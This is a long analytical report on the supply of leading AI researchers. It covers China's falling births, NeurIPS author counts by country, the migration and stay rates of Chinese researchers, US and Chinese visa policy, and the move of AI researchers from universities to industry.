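Higher university enrolment could offset only part of the fall in births. About 17.2 million pupils, most of them aged about 15, finished junior secondary school in 2025, and today's undergraduate intake equals about 62% of that group. Sending everyone to university could maintain that intake only if the age group shrank by no more than about 38%, but the 2025 birth cohort is 54% smaller than the group that finished junior secondary school that year. The comparison is approximate because most new undergraduates are about three years older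 than these pupils.

Postgraduate education has more room to grow. Today's intake equals about 8% of the same group of pupils, and about 18% of the 2025 birth cohort would have to enter postgraduate study to keep intake at today's level. That would be a large increase, but it is possible.

AI research needs only a small share of graduates. China awarded 1.17 million postgraduate degrees in 2025. If 1% of those graduates went into AI research, that would be nearly 12,000 people. If the number of graduates later fell by 26%, AI could still recruit as many people by attracting 1.35% of them. A small field that pays well can keep growing for a long time while the population shrinks, though the extra people it attracts would be lost to fields such as medicine, physics or engineering.

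These calculations count researchers without considering their ability. If the most able children already go to university and take doctorates, sending more of the other children will not produce more exceptional researchers. Halving births would then halve the number of exceptional researchers, regardless of enrolment. Expanding education makes up for this loss only where able children were previously missing out on it.

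Other large producers of researchers face less sudden changes. India has about 23 million births a year by United Nations estimates, nearly three times as many as China. The United States and the European Union each have 3.5 to 4 million. For 2015 to 2020, Jones gives fertility rates of 2.2 children per woman in India, 1.8 in the United States, 1.6 in Germany and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to stay stable without immigration. India therefore has the largest potential supply of researchers from births alone, but how many researchers it gets will depend on the later shares in the formula.

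### Why falling births take so long to matter

A child born in 2025 will reach university age in about 2043 and turn 25 in 2050. The number of pupils already at school shows how many young adults China will have before then.

| Group in 2025 | Number | Most turn 25 in about |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing junior secondary school | 17.2 million | 2035 |
| Finishing primary school | 18.6 million | 2038 |
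| Starting primary school | 14.6 million | 2044 |
| Newborn | 7.9 million | 2050 |

China will have more 25-year-olds in the late 2030s than in the mid-2030s. That number will fall sharply in the second half of the 2040s. Since people often finish doctorates in their late twenties, the record-low number of births in 2025 will hardly affect the number of new researchers before 2050.

The total number of researchers will respond more slowly still, because most will have started their careers earlier. Suppose a country recruits the same number of researchers every year and each works for 35 years. If recruitment suddenly halves, the workforce shrinks by about 1.4% of its original size each year and takes 35 years to fall by half.

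Sutskever forecasts that a system that learns as well as a person will arrive between about 2030 and 2045. Children born in 2025 will turn 25 in 2050, after that range ends. Many other forecasters expect AI to match leading researchers much sooner. Births in 2025 could affect who leads in AI only if progress takes decades longer than most people in the field now expect.

A government that wants more AI researchers by 2035 cannot get them by raising the birth rate, because everyone who will be 25 by then is already at least 15. It can instead train more of today's students, improve secondary schools or persuade physicists and mathematicians to change fields. Raising births is also difficult. According to Ford's *China* (2026), financial incentives for Chinese parents have not had the desired effect. Yi's *Can China reverse its demographic decline?* (2026) adds that when China ended its one-child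 policy in 2016, the projection for 2025 was 14.33 million births, nearly twice the actual number.

An ageing population may affect research budgets and hiring sooner. China's population aged 16 to 59 fell by 6.6 million in 2025, while the number of people over 60 rose by 13 million, according to BOFIT. A country with fewer workers and more pensioners has less money to spend on research, and its other industries will compete harder for young graduates. But AI research employs so few people that a government or a rich company could protect it from these pressures for many years.

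### Do young researchers make more discoveries?

The age of the population would matter more if important discoveries came mainly from young people. The economist Benjamin Jones studied Nobel prizewinners and great inventors in *Age and Great Invention* (2010). Over the twentieth century, the average age at which they did their most important work rose by about six years, and the age at which they began producing major ideas rose by about eight. Later innovators did not make up for the late start by being more productive after middle age. Jones argues that they started later because each generation has more to learn before it can add something new.

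When researchers start their careers later, the supply of research falls. If researchers are most productive between the ages of 23 and 60, starting eight years later removes about a fifth of those years, which has the same effect as making the cohort a fifth smaller. A later start also lengthens the delay between a change in births and its effect on research.

AI may be different because much of its essential knowledge is recent. Sutskever was in his mid-twenties when he worked on AlexNet, and the researcher who received Meta's $250 million offer was 24. But few people of any age had long experience of training large neural networks, so many leading researchers would be young even if youth were no advantage. Geoffrey Hinton, AlexNet's third author, was 64 at the time and had worked on neural networks for decades while most of the field ignored them.

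If AI research does favour the young, a country with many people in their twenties has an advantage while the field is changing fast. According to the table above, China will keep that advantage into the 2040s. As methods settle and the amount to learn grows, experience should matter more, so an older workforce will be less of a handicap.

### How much ability goes unused?

Most people who could do research never do. Jones notes that the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers in a population of more than 7 billion, or between one and two for every thousand people. Even if that count is far off, the number of researchers could grow for a long time while the world's population shrinks.

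Much of the unused ability is in poorer countries. China and India each have more people than the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined. Jones suggests that as China, India and other countries develop, the number of researchers in the world could rise three- or even sevenfold. Under his assumed benefits of scale, this would eventually raise incomes by a factor of 3<sup>1/3</sup> to 7<sup>1/3</sup>, or by 44 to 91%. If half of that gain came within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, comparable to all that population growth contributed in the United States after 1950.

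Women are another large group of potential researchers. Jones cites research by Brouillette showing that women made up less than 3% of American inventors on patents in 1976 and less than 12% in 2016. If women became inventors at the same rate as men, and the number of men stayed the same, a group of 88 men and 12 women would become 88 of each, a 76% increase that would offset most of a halving in births. Brouillette estimates that removing the barriers women face could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to American growth over the next century.

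A low share of women among inventors could also reflect different choices, so the size of the loss depends on why people do not become inventors. Bell and colleagues, whose work Jones reviews, studied the childhoods of American inventors. Children who grew up around inventors were much more likely to become inventors. Girls, children of some races and children from poor neighbourhoods had less contact with inventing as a career, and were less likely to enter it than other children with the same primary school mathematics scores. Bell and colleagues call the people lost in this way "lost Einsteins".

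Comparing children with equal scores makes it less likely that differences in ability explain the gap. But a primary school test cannot measure everything that makes someone a good researcher, and most patents are for modest inventions. The study is therefore better evidence that many capable people never become inventors than that many people as gifted as Einstein never do.

*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) comes closer to measuring exceptional ability. It follows contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best secondary school mathematicians from each country. Contestants with higher scores later did more important mathematical research. But those from poorer countries produced less than contestants from rich countries with the same scores, and were less likely to become mathematicians at all. Some of them may have used their talent in better-paid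 work outside mathematics, so it was not necessarily wasted.

The Olympiad can identify only students whose schools and countries prepare them to compete, so it misses others with equal ability. The students it identifies are already in their late teens. With a university place and funding, they could be doing AI research by the early 2030s, almost 20 years before children born in 2025 could.

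## Where are leading AI researchers trained, and where do they go to work?

A country that educates many able students may not keep them. Yang Zhilin took his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI. Ilya Sutskever spent his early childhood in the Soviet Union, grew up in Israel, took his degrees in Toronto and now runs an American company. Counts of Chinese and American AI researchers differ widely depending on whether they are based on where people were born, took their first degree, took their doctorate or work now.

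### Who counts as a leading researcher?

Most studies count authors at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which accepts roughly a quarter of the papers it receives. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, began the practice with the 2019 conference (MacroPolo 2020). *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes MacroPolo's second study, which used a random sample of 186 papers from the 2022 conference. Staff traced the careers of the papers' 867 authors through LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages. MacroPolo treats these people as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. It also traced all 955 authors whose papers were chosen for oral presentation, and treats them as the top 2%.

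The study uses the country of a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for birthplace, which it does not record, so it would count Sutskever as Canadian. Place of work is ambiguous too. For researchers at the American office of the Chinese company Tencent, MacroPolo records both the country where they work and their employer's home country.

The largest gap in these studies is that they miss company staff who no longer publish. The Economist, which repeated MacroPolo's study for the 2025 conference, warns that leading American researchers increasingly work at secretive frontier companies. Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, and Chinese companies that release their models openly may also encourage their staff to publish. Missing company researchers could matter because companies produced 87 of 2025's 95 notable AI models on their own, while universities produced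 one, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

The method also gives the seventh author of a paper as much weight as the first. MacroPolo's 2019 sample had about four authors per paper, while The Economist's 2025 sample had between six and seven.

### Three counts, six years

The Economist sampled 600 papers from the 2025 conference, written by almost 4,000 authors. The table compares its results with MacroPolo's. Some of the earlier figures come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The American first-degree figure for 2022 comes from The New York Times' *In One Key A.I. Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.*

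| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 51% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% | 12% |
| Working for Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working for American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |

China passed the United States before 2019 as the country where leading AI researchers earned their first degrees, but passed it as the country where they work only between 2022 and 2025. The second change is less certain. Co-authors often work in the same country, so the precision of these estimates depends more on the number of papers than on the number of people. MacroPolo gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points for its 186 papers. The same calculation gives about 4 points for 600 papers, so China's five-point lead as a place of work could partly be chance. The lead would also disappear if about one in seven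 top researchers at American organisations had stopped publishing while all those at Chinese organisations continued.

American institutions filled more author places at NeurIPS in 2025 than in 2019, but their share fell as Chinese institutions grew much faster. (Someone with two papers fills two places.) The conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and roughly 5,300 in 2025, and the average paper had more authors. On those figures, American institutions went from about 3,200 author places to about 11,000, and Chinese institutions from about 600 to 13,000. Researchers with a NeurIPS paper were therefore a much larger group in 2025 than in 2019.

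Other measures of quality are mixed. In 2022, far more of the top 2% of AI researchers still worked in the United States than in any other country, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). Stanford HAI reports that China produced 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024, but that American organisations released 50 notable models in 2025, compared with 30 from Chinese organisations.

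Broader counts include people who never publish at NeurIPS. Stanford HAI uses data from the firm Zeki, which identifies people from their papers, datasets and models. It counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. Switzerland and Singapore have the most per 100,000 inhabitants, at about 110, compared with 65 in the United States. Stanford HAI says that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but Zeki's data leave out China, so they cannot support that ranking. Digital Science, a data firm whose figures The Economist quotes, finds more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe combined. Students make up 47% of the Chinese total and about 30% of the Western one.

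### Are half the world's AI researchers in China?

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has repeatedly put China's share of AI talent at half, but he has described that share in different ways. In May 2025 he said that "China has 50% of the world's AI researchers" (Fortune, 2025). That October he said that about half of them were in China (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). Two weeks later he said that half of them *come from* China (Chon, 2025, *Nvidia’s Huang defends China tech talent at DC conference*). In 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel that half of AI *developers*, a much larger and vaguer group, were in China (*Jensen Huang*, 2026).

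Of recent NeurIPS authors, 51% took their first degree in China, but 37% work for Chinese organisations. The claim is therefore true if "half" refers to where they studied, but false if it refers to who employs them, because sampling error cannot explain the 13-point gap between 37% and half. Some authors work in China for foreign companies, but those companies would have to employ about one in eight of all NeurIPS authors there to bring the share working in China up to half.

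Digital Science's count comes closer to supporting Huang. If China has more researchers than the United States and Europe together, it has more than half of the researchers in those three places. But India, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore also have many AI researchers, so China's share of the world total could be below half. Counts of papers give a similar result. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports that mainland China and Hong Kong together supplied more than half the papers at one AI conference, and the United States about 32%. Hong Kong's share was 7.7%, so the mainland alone supplied between 42 and 50%.

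Huang also told Patel that most of the researchers in "all of these AI labs" are Chinese. The Economist examined 483 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The list includes designers, marketers and managers, and some people of Chinese origin took all their degrees elsewhere, so the share of researchers who are Chinese may be much higher. According to a leaked staff list, half the researchers at Meta's superintelligence lab were from China. Huang's claim may be true of some companies, but these figures don't show that it is true of the industry.

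American licence rules contributed to a $5.5 billion charge for Nvidia on chips it had intended to sell in China, and Dao Insights' *50% AI researchers are Chinese* puts the sales it stood to lose at $15 billion. Huang says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero. He argues that researchers in China will build on somebody else's technology if they can't buy American chips. That argument depends on how many researchers work in China, because those who took a first degree there and then moved to California can already use Nvidia's chips. Still, 37% of the world's leading researchers would be a large group of customers to lose, so his case does not depend on the figure being 50%.

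### How many stay?

The stay rate is the share of foreign-born graduates still working in a country some years after their degree. It has been very high for Chinese researchers in the United States. In MacroPolo's 2019 sample, 88% of those who had finished graduate study there stayed to work, and 10% went back to China. Sheehan and Zhuang put the long-run rate at around 90% for Chinese doctoral students in all subjects.

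Sheehan and Zhuang then tracked the 100 authors in that sample of 675 who had a Chinese first degree and were at American institutions in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or held temporary research posts. These figures imply that about 2.3% left American institutions each year. The 87% who remained is not strictly a stay rate, because the study follows everyone from 2019, whether they were students or already professors.

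Those six years included new restrictions on student visas, prosecutions of Chinese scientists (many of which collapsed) and a pandemic that cut most flights between the two countries. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Even so, few established AI researchers left. The sample had only 100 people, so the true share who stayed could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%, but it was large enough to reveal a mass return. The ten who went back to China were influential for such a small group. Two founded companies (one of them Moonshot), two took senior posts at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities.

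By contrast, The Economist found that among NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree and a foreign graduate degree, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. The results differ partly because this group includes people who studied in Britain, Singapore and elsewhere, and many who graduated after 2019. Established researchers with American jobs and families may stay while new graduates increasingly leave.

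Company secrecy may also inflate the rise from 12% to 28%. Suppose 100 Chinese students finish American doctorates, 80 stay and 20 return to China, and all of them publish. In a study of conference authors, 20% will be returners. If 40 of those who stayed then join companies that don't publish, 20 of the 60 authors in the next study will be returners, or 33%, even though no one else has gone back. Frontier companies have become much more secretive since 2019, which probably explains some of the rise.

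### DeepSeek's researchers

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced where the researchers on DeepSeek's first five papers had studied and worked. Of the 201 authors with a known employer or university, 111 had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at an American institution, 31 of them for only a year, and 15 had a current American affiliation. When the Hoover Institution extended the study to seven papers in June 2026, the share who had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions was almost the same, at 145 of 271, or 53.5%. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70% had ended up in China.

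Zegart and Johnston's data cannot support their conclusion that America trains researchers and then fails to keep them. The study includes only people who helped write a DeepSeek paper, so a Chinese graduate of Stanford who stayed in California to work for Google could not appear in it. It therefore cannot measure the share of researchers who stay in America. Sheehan and Zhuang avoid this problem by starting with people who were in the United States and following them over time.

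The Hoover data have other weaknesses. DeepSeek's author lists include people who labelled data or worked on business and legal matters. The catalogue that supplied the career histories links some authors to a children's hospital and a fuel-cell company, which suggests that it sometimes mixes up the records of people with the same name.

The study is better evidence of what China can do with people it trained itself. More than half of DeepSeek's authors appear never to have worked or studied abroad. The Economist looked at a smaller group, the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, and found that none held a foreign degree. A company can therefore get close to the frontier without first sending its researchers to America, although DeepSeek's staff could read American papers and study American models.

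### Has America stopped attracting researchers?

The most quoted statistic on this question is the AI Index's finding that moves to America by AI researchers and developers have fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. However, Stanford HAI's chart for this claim shows net flow (arrivals minus departures), which can fall much faster than arrivals. For example, if arrivals fell from 400 to 200 a month and departures from 200 to 180, arrivals would halve but net flow would drop by 90%, from 200 to 20.

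Stanford HAI puts America's net inflow at 324.6 at its peak in 2022 and 26.0 in 2025, both as 12-month averages. It also reports that arrivals and departures are both declining, so arrivals must have fallen by more. America has clearly become less attractive, but the published numbers don't show that 89% fewer people are coming. Its net inflow was still positive and about five times Britain's, which was the second largest among the countries in the data. The data again don't include China.

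AI researchers everywhere seem to be moving abroad less. MacroPolo found that 55% of NeurIPS authors worked outside their home country in 2019 and 42% in 2022. In 2019 nearly all authors with first degrees from India had gone abroad, but in 2022 a fifth worked in India. The AI Index is inconsistent on whether this trend has continued. One chapter describes India as becoming a net importer of AI talent, while another shows that in 2025 it had the largest net loss of any country covered.

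### American visa policy

A government can change how many foreign students arrive, how many stay after graduating, and how many experienced people come directly to a job. Student arrivals matter most for American AI. Non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-related doctorates that American universities award, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), and most of the Chinese researchers in these studies came as students.

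After a doctorate, many foreign researchers work on an H-1B visa, a temporary permit for skilled workers. Private employers compete for a limited number each year, while universities are exempt from the limit. In September 2025 President Donald Trump issued an order, initially lasting one year, that required employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker. The government later said the fee did not apply to people already in the country who were changing from a student visa. The order was therefore a much greater obstacle to hiring researchers from abroad than to hiring foreign graduates of American universities.

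The fee also burdens some employers more than others. It is about a tenth of a year's pay for someone a frontier company hires at $1 million, but more than many junior university researchers earn in a year. The US Chamber of Commerce challenged the fee in court and appealed after a federal judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025. A second change, which took effect in February 2026, gave jobs at higher wage levels a better chance in the annual H-1B lottery, which should help frontier companies at the expense of small startups.

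American policy on Chinese students changed direction within months. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the United States would revoke the visas of Chinese students who had links to the Communist Party or studied in critical fields. In August President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about its researchers' ties to China.

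Few effects of the 2025 rules on AI research have been measured. A survey by the Institute of International Education found that new international enrolment at American universities fell 17% in autumn 2025 from a year before, but this covers every subject and level. The AI Index measures AI researchers directly, but much of the decline it reports came before the new rules, so the rules cannot have caused that part. If the 80% drop it reports for the last year refers to net flow, the inflow had already fallen from about 325 in 2022 to 130 in 2024, about two thirds of the total decline since 2022.

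*China in Transition*, from the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, cites a March 2025 poll by the journal *Nature* in which about 75% of more than 1,600 researchers in the United States said they were considering leaving. Unhappy people are more likely to answer such a poll, and considering a move is much easier than making one. The harm that the H-1B fee may do to AI research is still a prediction.

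Stopping arrivals would shrink the workforce slowly. If Chinese researchers in the United States continued to leave at 2.3% a year and nobody replaced them, half would still be there after 30 years, ignoring retirement. The number of researchers in the youngest group would fall sooner, because most researchers arrive as students.

### Chinese recruitment and travel limits

China's government tries to bring researchers home through its Qiming Plan, which offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. The salary is far below what frontier companies pay, so the plan is more likely to attract university scientists than senior staff from OpenAI. The share of researchers who return has risen, but so has the number of good AI jobs in China, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how many would have returned anyway. Recent returners told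 The Economist that they had weighed the job market, interesting work and closeness to family against long hours and fierce competition.

China has also begun to try to attract foreigners. Since October 2025 it has offered the K visa to young science and technology graduates, who can apply without an employer's invitation. Researchers submitted their papers to the 2025 NeurIPS conference before the visa existed, so the counts above can't be used to judge whether it works.

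Some Chinese researchers cannot travel freely. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. If such limits spread, a high share of researchers staying in China will no longer show that they want to be there. The share of authors with Chinese first degrees who remained in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025. Travel limits explain little of this increase so far, because most of it came before these reports.

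### A large home population or the power to attract

China and the United States now employ similar numbers of leading researchers, but American organisations rely far more on people who took their first degree abroad. In The Economist's sample, 51% of authors took their first degree in China and 68% of those stayed, which comes to about 35% of all authors. Chinese organisations employ 37% of all authors, so on these rounded figures only about one in sixteen of their researchers took a first degree outside China. At American organisations, about 35% of researchers have an American first degree, another 35% have a Chinese one, and 30% have one from another country.

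The table shows how America's ability to attract researchers has changed. It gives the share of authors from each background who work for American institutions, calculated from the same published percentages.

| First degree in | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 91% | 86% | 93% |
| China | 55% | 34% | 22% |
| Anywhere else | 49% | 30% | 26% |

These numbers are approximate, and American companies' secrecy makes the recent ones too low. But America's share of researchers from the rest of the world, in the last row, also fell by almost half, mostly before 2022. That is hard to explain by anything China did to keep its own graduates. Few of the researchers from the rest of the world went to China, so most must have stayed at home or moved to third countries.

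The Economist suggests that by 2028 leading researchers based in China could outnumber those based in America by two to one. Extending the changes between 2022 and 2025 for three more years gives China 46% and America 22%. But the share of leading researchers with first degrees from China rose by only 4 points between 2022 and 2025, after rising by 18 in the previous three years. Most of the recent growth in China's workforce came from keeping more of its graduates, and it already keeps 68% of them. To increase its share of the workforce much further, China would have to produce a larger share of the world's researchers or attract foreigners in large numbers, which it has not yet done.

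The United States has about 4% of the world's people and employs 32% of these authors, so it could not hold its position with home-grown researchers alone. Simon (2026), in a policy brief on the two countries' talent systems, argues that skilled people give a country an advantage only if its institutions can turn their skills into knowledge and products. American companies have been able to offer foreign researchers more compute and higher pay than those researchers could find at home. The United States can lose this advantage faster than China can lose its large population, because a change in visa rules can turn away next year's doctoral students, while a fall in Chinese births will take decades to reduce the number of researchers.

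## What does university research culture contribute?

Most Chinese researchers at American companies first came to the United States as students, and AI companies everywhere recruit mainly people who learned to do research at a university. Besides teaching, universities offer a research culture, the habits and rules that affect which ideas people try. The term is vague, but outsiders can observe much of what it covers: whether researchers may pursue ideas that their field rejects, how long their funding lasts, how openly they publish, whether beginners work as apprentices to experienced researchers, and what it takes to get a permanent job.

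Companies can have these features too. Google published the transformer for anyone to use, and Yann LeCun did much of his early work on convolutional networks at Bell Labs, which belonged to the telephone company AT&T. And some university departments give little freedom to researchers outside the mainstream.

### Neural networks in Toronto and Montreal

Geoffrey Hinton moved from the United States to the University of Toronto in 1987, when few AI researchers believed in neural networks. According to *Reach 2025* (Do, 2025), he moved partly because the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which has public and private funding, offered him a fellowship. Sandusky (2024) reports in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* that CIFAR and Canada's natural sciences funding council, NSERC, supported his work despite widespread scepticism and repeated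 shortages of AI funding.

In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme on neural computation. The programme brought together researchers from several universities, including LeCun, who was by then in New York. Hinton directed it until 2013, according to CIFAR's *Geoffrey Hinton*. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*, which uses the programme's current name, lists renewals in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025, so the members had four to six years between renewals.

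AlexNet came eight years after the programme began and 25 years after Hinton's fellowship. A researcher who depended on three-year grants would have needed eight renewals to last 25 years. If each renewal had a hypothetical 80% chance of success, the work would have had a 17% chance of lasting that long. Five-year grants would have required only four renewals, raising the chance to 41%. Most researchers have more than one source of money, but the example shows why long grants matter most for ideas that reviewers doubt.

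The programme also trained people. Sutskever told Toronto Life that about ten students worked in Hinton's laboratory in the early 2000s, when there were few jobs in AI. In 2005 CIFAR held its first summer school, a week in Toronto for 28 participants, and the school now has more than 2,700 alumni. In the University of Toronto's *In his words*, Hinton credits his students with having "actually made things work". AlexNet is one example, since two of its three authors were his students.

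Hinton attributes the success to NSERC's willingness to fund curiosity-driven research. He says Canada has less research money than the United States but spends it wisely. He and CIFAR both have reason to think well of the arrangement, and people tell the story because the idea turned out to be right. A patient funder will also support many ideas that prove wrong, and nobody has compiled a list of those for comparison.

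Neural network research also survived outside Canada. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997 while working in Germany and Switzerland, and Hinton spent 1998 to 2001 in London. Without CIFAR, someone would probably still have shown what large neural networks could do, though perhaps some years later. The 25-year wait was also partly due to hardware, because the chips of 1987 could not have trained AlexNet. Canadian funding kept a group of researchers who believed in neural networks together and training students until computers were fast enough for large networks to work well.

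### What companies added

University researchers also supplied the data for AlexNet's success. ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs, came from an academic group led by Fei-Fei Li. Companies were already building much larger computers by then. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google Brain, which Google set up in 2011, trained networks on about 16,000 processors. In 2013 Google bought the startup that Hinton had formed with his students Alex Krizhevsky and Sutskever, and all three joined Google.

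After that, companies supplied most of the compute, much of the data and many of the engineers. They also supplied ideas, including the transformer, and free software that universities use, such as Google's TensorFlow and Meta's PyTorch. Universities now produce hardly any notable models, but they still produce methods such as FlashAttention, which came largely from a Stanford group in 2022.

Canada paid for much of the early work, but an American company bought the startup that came out of it. The Canadian government responded with a national AI strategy, under which CIFAR helped launch research institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. Because the researchers had published their methods, people in any country could use them. Long-term funding of basic research therefore helps the whole field, but it gives the funding country a lead only to the extent that the researchers and their students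 stay.

### Who leaves the universities?

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured AI research's move to industry in a 2023 paper in *Science*. Eastwood, in *Study*, reports that they found about 70% of people with a doctorate in AI took jobs in companies, up from 20% two decades earlier. The number of AI research professors had stayed roughly flat since 2006, while company hiring had risen eightfold. Companies built the largest model of the year 96% of the time, and their models averaged 29 times the size of academic ones.

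Akcigit and three co-authors followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States between 2001 and 2021 by linking their publications to confidential employment records at the US Census Bureau. They counted people as AI researchers if they had published more papers in AI or a neighbouring field, such as data science, than in any other field. The employment records show each person's earnings and employer every quarter, even if the person stops publishing. Similar studies usually rely on surveys or publications, and so lose track of people who stop publishing.

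The share of these researchers who worked outside universities rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The highest salaries inside and outside universities also diverged. The table shows the pay that put a researcher in the top 1%, in 2015 dollars.

| | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Difference | $294,000 | about $1.5 million |

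The pay gap between AI researchers in industry and those in universities grew fivefold, while the gap among scientists in all fields grew by only 75%. The industry figure for AI is probably too low, because the records include shares and options only once they have vested or the employee has exercised them. Average pay for AI researchers in universities fell by 22% after inflation, at least partly because the field grew quickly and a larger share of its university researchers were doctoral students and part-time teachers. Professors' pay did not necessarily fall by that much.

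About 2.2% of academic AI researchers left for industry each year around 2010, and 3.4% by the end of the period. Among those under 40, the rate rose from 4.4% to 6.6%. At 6.6% a year, a group of young researchers would lose half its members in ten years if none of them came back. Some of these departures are ordinary graduations, though. A doctoral student who has published a paper and is paid as a teaching assistant counts as an academic, so taking a first job at a company counts as leaving.

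After 2017, the year of the transformer paper, the rate at which young researchers left for large, old companies (at least 20 years old, with at least 1,000 employees) rose from 2.6% to 3.8% a year, while the rate for all other employers stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues point out that large technology companies had the data and computers to make use of the transformer. The timing is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

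Among AI researchers who stayed in academia, the share with a second job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. The records behind these figures omit most consulting work.

The data end before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, so they leave out the most extreme pay. "Industry" also includes hospitals and every other employer that isn't a university or a similar school. The estimates are therefore a good guide to the direction of the change but probably understate its extent.

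### From papers to patents

When a researcher leaves a university for industry, the public may lose access to their findings as well as a teacher. Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who moved from a university to industry with researchers of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year. Because everyone in the comparison changed jobs, it partly controls for differences between people who like to move and people who don't. The two groups' output had followed similar trends before the move.

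Three years after the move, those who had gone to industry were publishing about 64% fewer papers a year, relative to the other group, and receiving more than six times as many patents. Their pay had risen by an extra 63%, compared with an extra 23% for scientists in all fields who made such a move.

National totals show the same pattern. By the end of the period, industry employed about 68% of AI researchers but produced 32% of AI papers. The average university researcher therefore published roughly 4.5 times as many papers as the average industry researcher, up from 2.5 times around 2000. Companies may have done as much research as universities, or more, but published less of it. Patents describe inventions but restrict who may use them, and a company can keep its most valuable training methods secret instead.

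*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) studied about 150,000 computer scientists through their conference papers and online career profiles. The share of new PhDs working in universities three years after graduation fell from 61% in 2005 to 47% in 2020. The share at six large technology companies (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5% to 11%.

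Miserocchi and colleagues also showed how companies choose whom to hire. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers, so the team could compare authors whose papers scored similarly but had different outcomes. Acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate). University scientists who referee papers without pay therefore help companies find the best university students.

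Five years after moving to one of the six companies, researchers published 46% fewer AI papers and 65% fewer papers in other areas of computer science than those who had taken tenure-track posts, which can lead to permanent professorships. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that these moves reduce published research by about 1,050 AI papers a year, equal to a fifth of the number NeurIPS accepted in 2025, and by nearly 2,000 papers in other areas. But the researchers who moved produced more of the most cited AI papers than before. On this evidence, the lost papers were mainly less cited AI papers and papers in other areas of computer science. The data stop in 2023, and frontier companies have since become more secretive.

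Hiring professors away from universities may eventually hurt the companies too. Suppose that companies hire ten professors, each of whom would have trained one new PhD every two years, and that 70% of those PhDs would have gone into industry. The companies gain ten researchers at once but lose 3.5 recruits a year, so after about three years they employ fewer researchers than if they had not hired the professors. The loss would be smaller if other professors took over the students, and an experienced professor may be worth several new graduates. Even if the companies lose overall, each has little reason to hold back, because its rivals would share the benefit.

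### What researchers say they lack

If universities are losing people because companies have more compute, giving professors access to chips might keep them. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 survey in which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked AI researchers what held their work back. CSET listed 27,172 authors at American institutions who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and added 3,894 people in industry. It received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, a response rate below 2%. Of those who finished the survey, 67% worked in universities and 29% in industry.

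When asked about the project they thought had contributed most to the field in the previous five years, 90% of respondents said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success. Only 52% said the same of large amounts of compute, and 51% of unique data. If their own project's budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would first spend the money on data. Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of people or data than for lack of compute.

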